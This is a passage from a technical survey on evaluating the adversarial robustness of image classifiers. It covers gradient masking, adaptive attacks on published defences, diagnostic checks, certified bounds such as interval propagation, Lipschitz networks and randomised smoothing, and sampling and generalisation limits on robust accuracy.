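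One of the 13 was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss consists of small plateaus separated by jumps, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. The designers invalidated the gradient deliberately. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the defense was combined with adversarial training. They had tested gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks, but no attack that queried the defended network directly without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

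An attack can also optimise the wrong objective. Another defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image as adversarial if the noise shifts the logits too far towards another class. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples, even when the attack averaged over the noise. But their attack pushed the network's confidence in the wrong class abnormally high, which the test could detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an unaltered image of another class and searched for a perturbation that would match its logits. The defence then detected only 17% of the adversarial examples. When they also averaged the new objective over the noise, it detected none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

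Better optimisation would not have helped the designers' attack, because a higher loss did not mean a more successful adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in several other evaluations. They conclude that no fixed procedure can replace studying each defence, but they do not claim that all the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

### TRADES and the random seed

Masking can also arise by accident in a standard training method. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using identical settings but different random seeds. Two of the networks had these accuracies:

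| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who chose between the two networks by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. Square Attack reveals the problem because it finds many more errors than PGD, which should not happen when PGD can use the gradient and Square Attack cannot.

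How often runs were unstable depended on the training settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. With a weight of 3 on the robustness term and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. With a weight of 6, at most one run in ten was unstable at any setting.

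Li and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. During training, TRADES searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output and then adjusts the weights to reduce that change. In the unstable runs, the network was at times more accurate on the attacked training images than on the unaltered ones, so the training attack was no longer making the images harder to classify. These results undermine TRADES figures measured with a short PGD attack, but not those from AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack and detected the failure.

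### Diffusion purification

The longest-running dispute is over defences that combine several causes of masking. One such defence, DiffPure (2022), adds random noise to an image, then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. A classifier then labels the result. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails against such defences: gradients vanish or explode over the long computation, storing every step takes too much memory, and the output is highly random.

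DiffPure saved memory by approximating the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the result depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was originally 71.29%, then fell to 51.13% in the 2023 evaluation and to 45.83% under *ADBM*'s own attack on a sample of 512 images.

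The later attacks compute exact gradients by checkpointing. The attack in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) stores only the intermediate images and the random noise from each step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying its derivative into the gradient. This takes longer, but the memory needed to compute the gradient no longer grows with the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai measured 42.75% for a version of DiffPure whose original figure was 70.64%.

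Du and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a randomised network classifies an unaltered image correctly on 95% of draws. An evaluator who checks one draw after each of 100 attack steps, and stops at the first error, has a 99.4% chance of recording a successful attack even if the attack never changes the image. This error rate is realistic, because one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified an unaltered image on 5% to 10% of attempts.

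Du and colleagues save the altered images and classify each one again with 50 fresh random draws, averaging the outputs. When they applied this procedure to *DiffAttack*, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original *DiffAttack* paper. They attribute part of such differences to counting an attack as successful after the first random error. A low robust accuracy for a randomised defence is therefore reliable only if the errors persist on new draws.

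More recent evaluations of purification use stricter methods. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 passes through the whole purification process for each image. According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that purification collapsed under correct gradients even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies.

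The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two defenses, JPEG compression and random noise, for AI agents that read web-shop pages. Both seemed to work against an attacker who did not know about them, but an attack that used BPDA for the compression and averaged over the noise removed most of the apparent robustness.

### Diagnostic checks

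Some failures leave visible signs. Athalye and colleagues listed five, and Carlini and colleagues expanded them into a longer set of checks. These are the most widely applicable:

| Check | Sign that the attack has failed | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | One step causes more errors | Saturation, which stops both attacks |
| Increase the budget | Accuracy stops falling while it is still above chance | An attack that works only at large budgets |
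| Double the number of steps | Accuracy falls further | A search stuck on a plateau |
| Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image | They cause errors that the attack missed | Rare adversarial examples |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed | Randomised networks, which can defeat both |
| Transfer examples from a similar network | They cause errors that the attack missed | Networks with different weaknesses |
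| Fix the defence's random choices | The attack still fails | Poor averaging once the choices vary again |

Running an attack with a very large budget can reveal that it is failing. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give all these grey images the same label, so on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has missed errors. An attack that brings accuracy near zero at this budget may still miss errors at 8/255.

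Random search can detect a badly failed attack, but it gives little reassurance when it finds nothing. If one allowed perturbation in a billion causes an error, a million random tries have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

Doubling the number of steps tests whether the search has converged, but a search can converge without finding the strongest adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 evaluations of the network. A gradient-free attack that stops after 1,000 evaluations is therefore a poor test for gradient masking.

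Transfer attacks take little effort to run, but even the best usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues. They can still show that a white-box attack has failed. The original paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack and 67% under a transfer attack. The white-box attacker had strictly more information and should have done at least as well, so the lower accuracy under the transfer attack showed that the white-box attack was missing errors.

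A warning sign shows that an attack is incomplete, but not how vulnerable the network is. One of the five signs appeared on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where the gradient-free Square Attack found more errors than any other attack in AutoAttack. The attacks in AutoAttack together still left 88.50% of images correctly classified.

The absence of warning signs is even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues call their list of signs "neither necessary nor sufficient". *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, and gives a counterexample.

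Another approach is to examine the attack's search. Li and colleagues compute how much more the loss could rise within the perturbation set if the gradient stayed the same as at the attack's final point. A value near zero suggests that the attack has reached a local maximum. In their unstable TRADES runs, this measure rose sharply while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly. It cannot detect saturation, though, because a zero gradient also makes the measure zero.

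*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) records every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained to classify images of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. However, the losses came from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. The comparison mainly shows that a loss curve at one ε does not reliably indicate robustness at another.

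Durgule also measured how well the gradient directions at successive steps agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, which had the higher robust accuracy. Li and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign of masking. The low value for the ε = 0.2 network could be a false alarm, but masking can't be ruled out because Durgule measured robust accuracy only with PGD and did not run a gradient-free attack.

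### How much it means to survive an attack

Proponents of attack-based evaluation can reply that a network that has survived strong adaptive attacks is more likely to be robust than one that nobody has tried to break. Carlini and colleagues agree, and regard failed attempts to defeat a defence as the reason to believe in it when there is no proof. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the evaluation would have found adversarial examples if the network had them, a question posed by Uesato and colleagues.

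Suppose an evaluator thinks that one new defence in ten is robust, and that a robust defence always survives an attack. If the attack exposes only 10% of the non-robust defences, surviving it raises the probability that a defence is robust from 10% to 11%. The probability rises to 53% if the attack exposes 90% of them, and to 92% if it exposes 99%.

Designers' own tests seem to be nearer the weak end of this range. All 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had passed their designers' evaluations but proved less robust than those evaluations had indicated. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they did not select them by whether the attacks succeeded. Independent tests are stronger evidence, but there are few of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated existing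 ones, so a defence may remain unbroken because nobody else has examined it.

Adversarial training has held up much better against later attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy reported in 2017 by less than two percentage points. Before that, Athalye and colleagues had failed to invalidate the original results, and SPSA had found almost no errors that PGD missed on a similar network. Uesato and colleagues also cite work on small networks in which PGD came close to the true worst case.

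This is good evidence that strong attacks overestimate the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks by only a few percentage points, at least on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. It is not proof, since all these attacks search locally and could miss the same isolated errors. The evidence also does not carry over to defences that add randomness, a non-differentiable step or a long purification process, even if the underlying classifier was adversarially trained.

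## Bounding the risk from the other side: verification and certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that also have such a proof. True robust accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy, because every certified image is robust, and it cannot be higher than accuracy under attack. On a given test set, with the zero-one loss, attacks and certificates therefore enclose the adversarial risk:

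1 − accuracy under attack ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 1 − certified accuracy.

The lower bound from attacks and the upper bound from certification can be very close. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained an MNIST network that classifies 94.64% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, and certified 93.98% of them as robust at that radius. The adversarial risk on the test set is therefore between 5.36% and 6.02%, so AutoAttack underestimates it by at most 0.66 percentage points.

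Certificates can also prove that one network is more robust than another. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 88.50% under AutoAttack at the same budget, and a better attack could only lower that figure. The newer network's certified accuracy is higher than 88.50%, so it is provably more robust on this test set.

### Exact verification

Most of this work concerns networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. An exact verifier computes the smallest margin between the correct class and any other class over the whole perturbation set. If that minimum is above zero, the image is robust.

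Consider a network with two inputs and the output

1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

whose answer is correct while the output is positive. At the input (0, 0) the output is 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move each input up or down by ε. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the second ReLU is zero and the output is 1 − (x₁ − x₂), which is lowest at (ε, −ε), where it equals 1 − 2ε. If x₂ is larger, the same reasoning gives the same minimum. If the two are equal, the output is 1. The network is therefore robust at (0, 0) for every ε below 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 the input (0.5, −0.5) brings the output down to zero.

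The calculation split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs were active. Within each case the network is linear, so linear programming can find the minimum efficiently. Bastani and colleagues solved one such case per image in their attack, but a proof has to cover every case. With 50 ReLUs that could be active or inactive, there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion.

A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, by translating logic problems into networks. Each problem is a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. No known algorithm does this efficiently in all cases.

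Build a network with one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Set every input to 0.5 and the budget to 0.5, so that the attacker can reach any values between 0 and 1. Let the network's score be the sum of these terms:

- For each clause, a term such as ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). For true and false values, it is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- For each variable, the term a − ReLU(2a − 1). It is 0 if a is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.

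No term is negative, and the score at the starting point is positive. The score reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If a score of zero counts as an error, the network has an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution. An efficient exact verifier would therefore also solve the logic problem efficiently. The construction needs only one layer of ReLUs.

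NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers can still succeed on particular networks. According to Melis and colleagues, the leading ones use branch and bound. They first compute a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise they split the problem, for example into the cases where one ReLU is active or inactive, and bound each part again. The running time can still grow exponentially. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size required special training that limited what they could learn.

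### Interval propagation and linear relaxation

Incomplete methods compute bounds with little computation. They never certify an image that is not robust, but they may fail to certify one that is. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. The lower end of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The method applies a ReLU to each end separately. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

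In the two-input network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −2ε and 2ε, so the two ReLUs each lie between 0 and 2ε. Interval propagation subtracts both upper bounds, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 4ε on the output. This bound is positive only for ε below 0.25.

| Budget ε | True minimum | Interval bound | Attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | fails | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | fails | no |
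| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | fails | no |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | can succeed | no |

For ε between 0.25 and 0.5, no adversarial example exists, so the attack finds none, but the bound is too loose to certify this. Intervals record the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on each other, so the bound allows both ReLUs to equal 2ε at once, although one of them is always zero.

Linear relaxation keeps some of that dependence by enclosing each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For an input z between −2ε and 2ε, the upper line is z/2 + ε, which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. In the example, z is x₁ − x₂ for one ReLU and x₂ − x₁ for the other, so the terms in x cancel and the two upper lines add up to 2ε. The output is then at least 1 − 2ε, which is the exact answer.

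The relaxation does not work this well on every network. In the network built from a logic formula, the upper line for ReLU(2a − 1) is a, so the lower bound for each variable's term is a − a = 0. The lower bound for each clause is also 0. The relaxation therefore gives a bound of zero whether or not the formula has a solution, and a verifier has to split the problem into cases.

In a deep network the intervals widen at every layer, and for ordinary networks they soon become too wide to prove anything. Certified training includes the bound in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that keep the bound tight. Training on linear relaxations has given worse results than training on intervals, even though their bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and so harder to optimise.

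Recent methods combine an interval loss with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues first train a teacher network adversarially. They then train a second network of the same design to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on attacked images, while an interval term in the loss keeps the second network's bounds narrow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the second network has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, compared with 55.99% for a network trained with the interval loss alone.

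### Limiting how fast the score can change

Another kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K·d. If the margin at an image is m, no perturbation shorter than m/K can reduce the margin to zero.

In the two-input network, the steepest slope in the ℓ2 norm is √2, so the certified radius is 1/√2, about 0.71. This equals the distance to the adversarial example at (0.5, −0.5). For a large network, computing the best Lipschitz constant is infeasible, so certifiers usually multiply the constants of the layers. Here the first layer can stretch a distance by a factor of 2 and the output layer by √2, so the product is 2.83 and the certified radius is 0.35, half the true value. The bound is loose because the first layer never produces the direction that the output layer would stretch most.

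In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduce this loss by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. They scaled such networks to two billion parameters. With additional generated training images, one of their CIFAR-10 networks reaches a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, about 0.14. On ImageNet, without additional images, they reach 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.0. The previous best Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 14.2% at 1.0.

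These proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. Jung and Szyller cite earlier work showing that an adversary can exploit rounding errors to break a certified guarantee. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) includes the rounding error in the proof. Its certifier rejects any network with a layer where the number of inputs times the relative rounding error is 1 or more, because the bound would be useless. In 16-bit arithmetic, this rules out the paper's CIFAR-10 network, because 3,072 inputs times a relative rounding error of about 0.0005 is about 1.5.

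### The CLEVER score: an estimate of a bound

A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space can be much larger than the steepest slope near one image. In 2018, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed the CLEVER score, which estimates the local slope from samples. The evaluator draws batches of random points around the image, computes the size of the margin's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. The evaluator then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these values and takes its upper endpoint as the estimated maximum slope. The score is the margin divided by this slope, capped at the radius of the sampled region. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each rival class.

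For the two-input network under ℓ∞, the gradient is measured by the sum of its absolute entries, which is 2 wherever x₁ and x₂ differ. The score is therefore 1/2, the correct distance. But the samples may miss the steepest region, and the curve may not extrapolate correctly to it. If the estimated slope is too low, the score overstates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A certificate gives a lower bound on that distance and a successful attack gives an upper bound, but the CLEVER score can be too high or too low.

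Ian Goodfellow made this objection the same year in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He argued that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound, and that gradient masking causes CLEVER to overestimate robustness, as it does with attacks. Suppose the two-input network first rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1. The adversarial example at (0.5, −0.5) remains, but the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, so the estimated slope is zero and the score rises to the largest value allowed.

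Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that evaluators can compute the gradients with BPDA, which replaces such a rounding step with a smooth approximation. They also derived a second version of the score from a guarantee for twice-differentiable networks. A step function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the original theory did not cover examples like Goodfellow's. The reply is a good answer for evaluators who know that a network masks its gradients and can see where. The more basic objection remains that both versions estimate a maximum from samples. A CLEVER score is best read as a rough indication of distance, and it cannot replace a certificate in the inequality above.

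### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but it comes with a proof. It turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g considers many copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the class that f gives most often. If f returns that class with probability p, above one half, then Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

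σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. (If the probability p₂ of the runner-up class is also known, the radius is σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], which is at least as large.)

The proof uses the worst case among all base classifiers that return the top class with probability p around x. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, this classifier's probability of returning the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the probability is 63% at d = 0.5, which is still a majority, and 47% at d = 0.6. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the top class keeps its majority up to the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed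 without more information about f.

The theorem makes no assumption about how f works, so f can be a network of any size and can include a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. The certificate uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the likely top class and 10,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. The error rate is set at 0.001, so the chance of a false certificate for any one image is at most 0.1%. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

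Sampling also reduces the certified radius. If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is about 0.987, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.55 instead of the 0.58 that p = 0.99 would give. Even if all 10,000 agree, the bound is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

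The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base network f. An attacker may still fool f with a tiny perturbation, so certifying g and then deploying f to save time gives no guarantee. Deploying g requires running f on many noisy copies of each input, and there is a small chance that the vote will differ from the ideal g's prediction.

### Certified and attacked accuracy side by side

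The highest figures in recent comparisons come from different networks. The table combines certified accuracies reported by Melis et al. and Hedayatnia et al. with AutoAttack figures collected by Bunzel.

| Data, norm and budget | Highest certified accuracy | Highest accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.39% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 63.4% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | none reported | 62.12% |
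| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | 64% | none reported |

The first certified figure comes from SortNet, a network specially designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The second comes from a 2019 smoothing method and is slightly higher than the 62.8% that Hedayatnia's group obtained with their own. The certified ImageNet figure also comes from smoothing. It is far higher than the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, but it was measured on only 100 images, so it could be off by several points in either direction.

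The two ImageNet figures concern very different perturbations, though the numbers look similar. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. An ℓ2 certificate would need that radius to cover the ℓ∞ budget. The largest radius Hedayatnia and colleagues report is 3.0, at which they certify 29% of images.

On CIFAR-10 the budgets match, but 40.39% and 75.28% come from different networks, and the most robust network under attack has no reported certificate. The 35-point gap is therefore not the share of images left undecided for any one network. Pairs of figures for the same network are more informative. The next table adds BRONet, a Lipschitz network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

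| CIFAR-10 network | Norm and budget | Certified | AutoAttack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.3% |
| Certified training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | about 0% | 41.99% | about 42% |
| BRONet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% |
| BRONet | ℓ2, 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
| BRONet | ℓ2, 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |

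An undecided image either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is robust but could not be certified. The figures alone don't show which. This matters little for the networks with certified training, which leave very few images undecided, but a great deal for the adversarially trained network, which served as the teacher at 8/255. The verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds, so the network's true robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere from about zero to 42%. The record of strong attacks on adversarially trained networks suggests that it is near 42%. Croce and colleagues take a similar view and leave certificates out of RobustBench, because certificates often severely underestimate the robustness of networks that were not trained for certification.

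BRONet's undecided share grows with the budget, probably because its certificate assumes the margin falls at the fastest rate the network permits anywhere, while the margin around most images falls more slowly. AutoAttack may also have missed some errors.

Certified training leaves only a small gap, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the certified network classifies 53.69% of them correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher, which has the same architecture. Melis and colleagues examined this trade-off on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by gradually reducing the weight of the interval term in training. Accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply while accuracy under attack kept improving. Past that point, a developer who chose networks by certified accuracy would reject the ones that resist attacks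 best.

Attacking a certified network is still worthwhile because it can expose a faulty proof or program. If accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy on the same images and budget, at least one of the two calculations is wrong. Jung and Szyller looked for such contradictions by running targeted attacks on a smoothed network and on one trained with interval bounds and linear relaxation. They found no counterexample within any certified radius.

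## From the test set to the population: sampling error and learnability

Attacks give a lower bound on the adversarial risk on a particular set of test images, and certificates give an upper bound. A deployed network will process other images, so an evaluator must also account for sampling error in the test set. This calculation is routine if the test images were not used to develop the network. Inferring the risk on new images from the training images is much harder.

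### Margins of error for robust accuracy

Suppose an evaluator could compute the inner maximum exactly for every image. With the zero-one loss, each image would contribute 0 or 1, and the robust test error would be an ordinary average of n independent draws whose expected value is the adversarial risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray:

P( |test error − risk| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

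Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). This is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and 4.3 points for 1,000. Expensive evaluations often use fewer. The margin is 6.0 points for the 512 images in *ADBM*'s attack on diffusion purification, and 13.6 points for the 100 images behind the highest certified ImageNet accuracy. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any risk. For a robust accuracy near 75%, the usual normal approximation gives 0.85 points on 10,000 images.)

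A real attack may fail to find the inner maximum. The inequality still applies, but the interval then covers the surrogate adversarial risk, which is the error rate of that attack on the whole population. For example, the k-winners-take-all defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 0.16%. The table gives the 95% interval around the 50.0% figure for test sets of different sizes.

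| Test images | Margin (points) | Interval for accuracy under the original attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 36.4% to 63.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 45.7% to 54.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 48.6% to 51.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 49.9% to 50.1% |

The search error was about 50 percentage points, almost 37 times the sampling margin for 10,000 images. Testing more images would narrow the confidence interval around the incorrect estimate but would not reduce the search error.

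An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and an upper bound requires a certificate. If an attack breaks 40% of 10,000 images, the risk is at least 38.8% with 95% confidence. For the MNIST network with certified training in the previous section, the two methods placed the risk on the test set between 5.36% and 6.02%. Widening this range by 1.4 points at each end gives a 95% interval of 4.0% to 7.4% for the population. For this network, the random choice of test images now contributes more uncertainty than the search for adversarial examples.

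Comparisons between networks tested on the same images can be more precise than these margins suggest. Suppose network A survives an attack on 7,528 of 10,000 images and network B survives it on 7,371. Their separate intervals overlap, but the difference between them depends only on the images where one network survives and the other fails. If A alone survives on 500 images and B alone on 343, A leads by 1.57 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 0.6. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still arise if the attack missed existing adversarial examples on two percentage points more of the images for A than for B.

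### Robust accuracy on the training images

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to training images, because the network depends on them. If the network had not been trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the inequality would give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a robust accuracy of about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images for a network with standard adversarial training.

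Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same gap of about 50 points. Their network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of the gap was specific to robustness. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and the gap was small.

They traced the problem to the amount of data, using a model with two Gaussian classes. The class means are θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d in d dimensions, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, averaging about ε²√d such examples gives a robust classifier, and no algorithm can succeed with many fewer. (The upper and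 lower bounds differ by a factor of log d.)

Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, the noise has standard deviation 5, and ε is 0.25. The typical errors are:

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Error under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.005% | about 50% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | about 7% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | about 0.03% |

Weights learned from one example are mostly noise. Their average absolute value is about 4.1, while the useful part of each weight has size 1. On new inputs the effects of this noise largely cancel, and the score averages 10,000 for class +1. But the best attack lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, which is slightly more than the average score. Using θ itself as the weights would give a robust classifier, since the attack would lower the score by only 2,500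 and almost never succeed. One example is not enough to find such a classifier.

The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm because the same perturbation works against all of them. The best estimate of θ from a few noisy examples has small entries. If none exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract this estimate from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Given what the learner knows, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

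How much extra data robustness requires depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate of an input is exactly 1 or −1. A classifier that first replaces each coordinate by its sign undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single training example is again enough for robustness. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data that Schmidt and colleagues needed for robustness on MNIST. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

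### Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

Yin and colleagues studied the gap between training and test data through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. To compute it, assign a random sign to each of the n training examples, find the function in the class whose values correlate best with the signs, and average that correlation over all choices of signs. For a loss between 0 and 1, every function in the class satisfies the following inequality with probability at least 1 − δ:

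adversarial risk ≤ adversarial training loss + 2·(Rademacher complexity) + 3·√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The complexity term is that of the adversarial loss, with the inner maximum computed exactly. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.8 percentage points, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity term.

For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓ2 norm of at most W, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε increases the Rademacher complexity by at most εW·√(d/n). Yin and colleagues proved that the adversarial complexity is also at least a constant times this amount. The factor √d (about 55 for CIFAR-10) appears because the attack's effect is proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which can be as large as W√d when the ℓ2 norm is W. Limiting the ℓ1 norm instead removes this factor. In experiments with 1,000 MNIST training images, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between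 adversarial training and test error.

They also proved a lower bound with a factor of √d for neural networks. The bound is on the complexity of the whole class of networks, so it does not rule out a training method that finds networks with a much smaller gap.

### Learnability for every distribution

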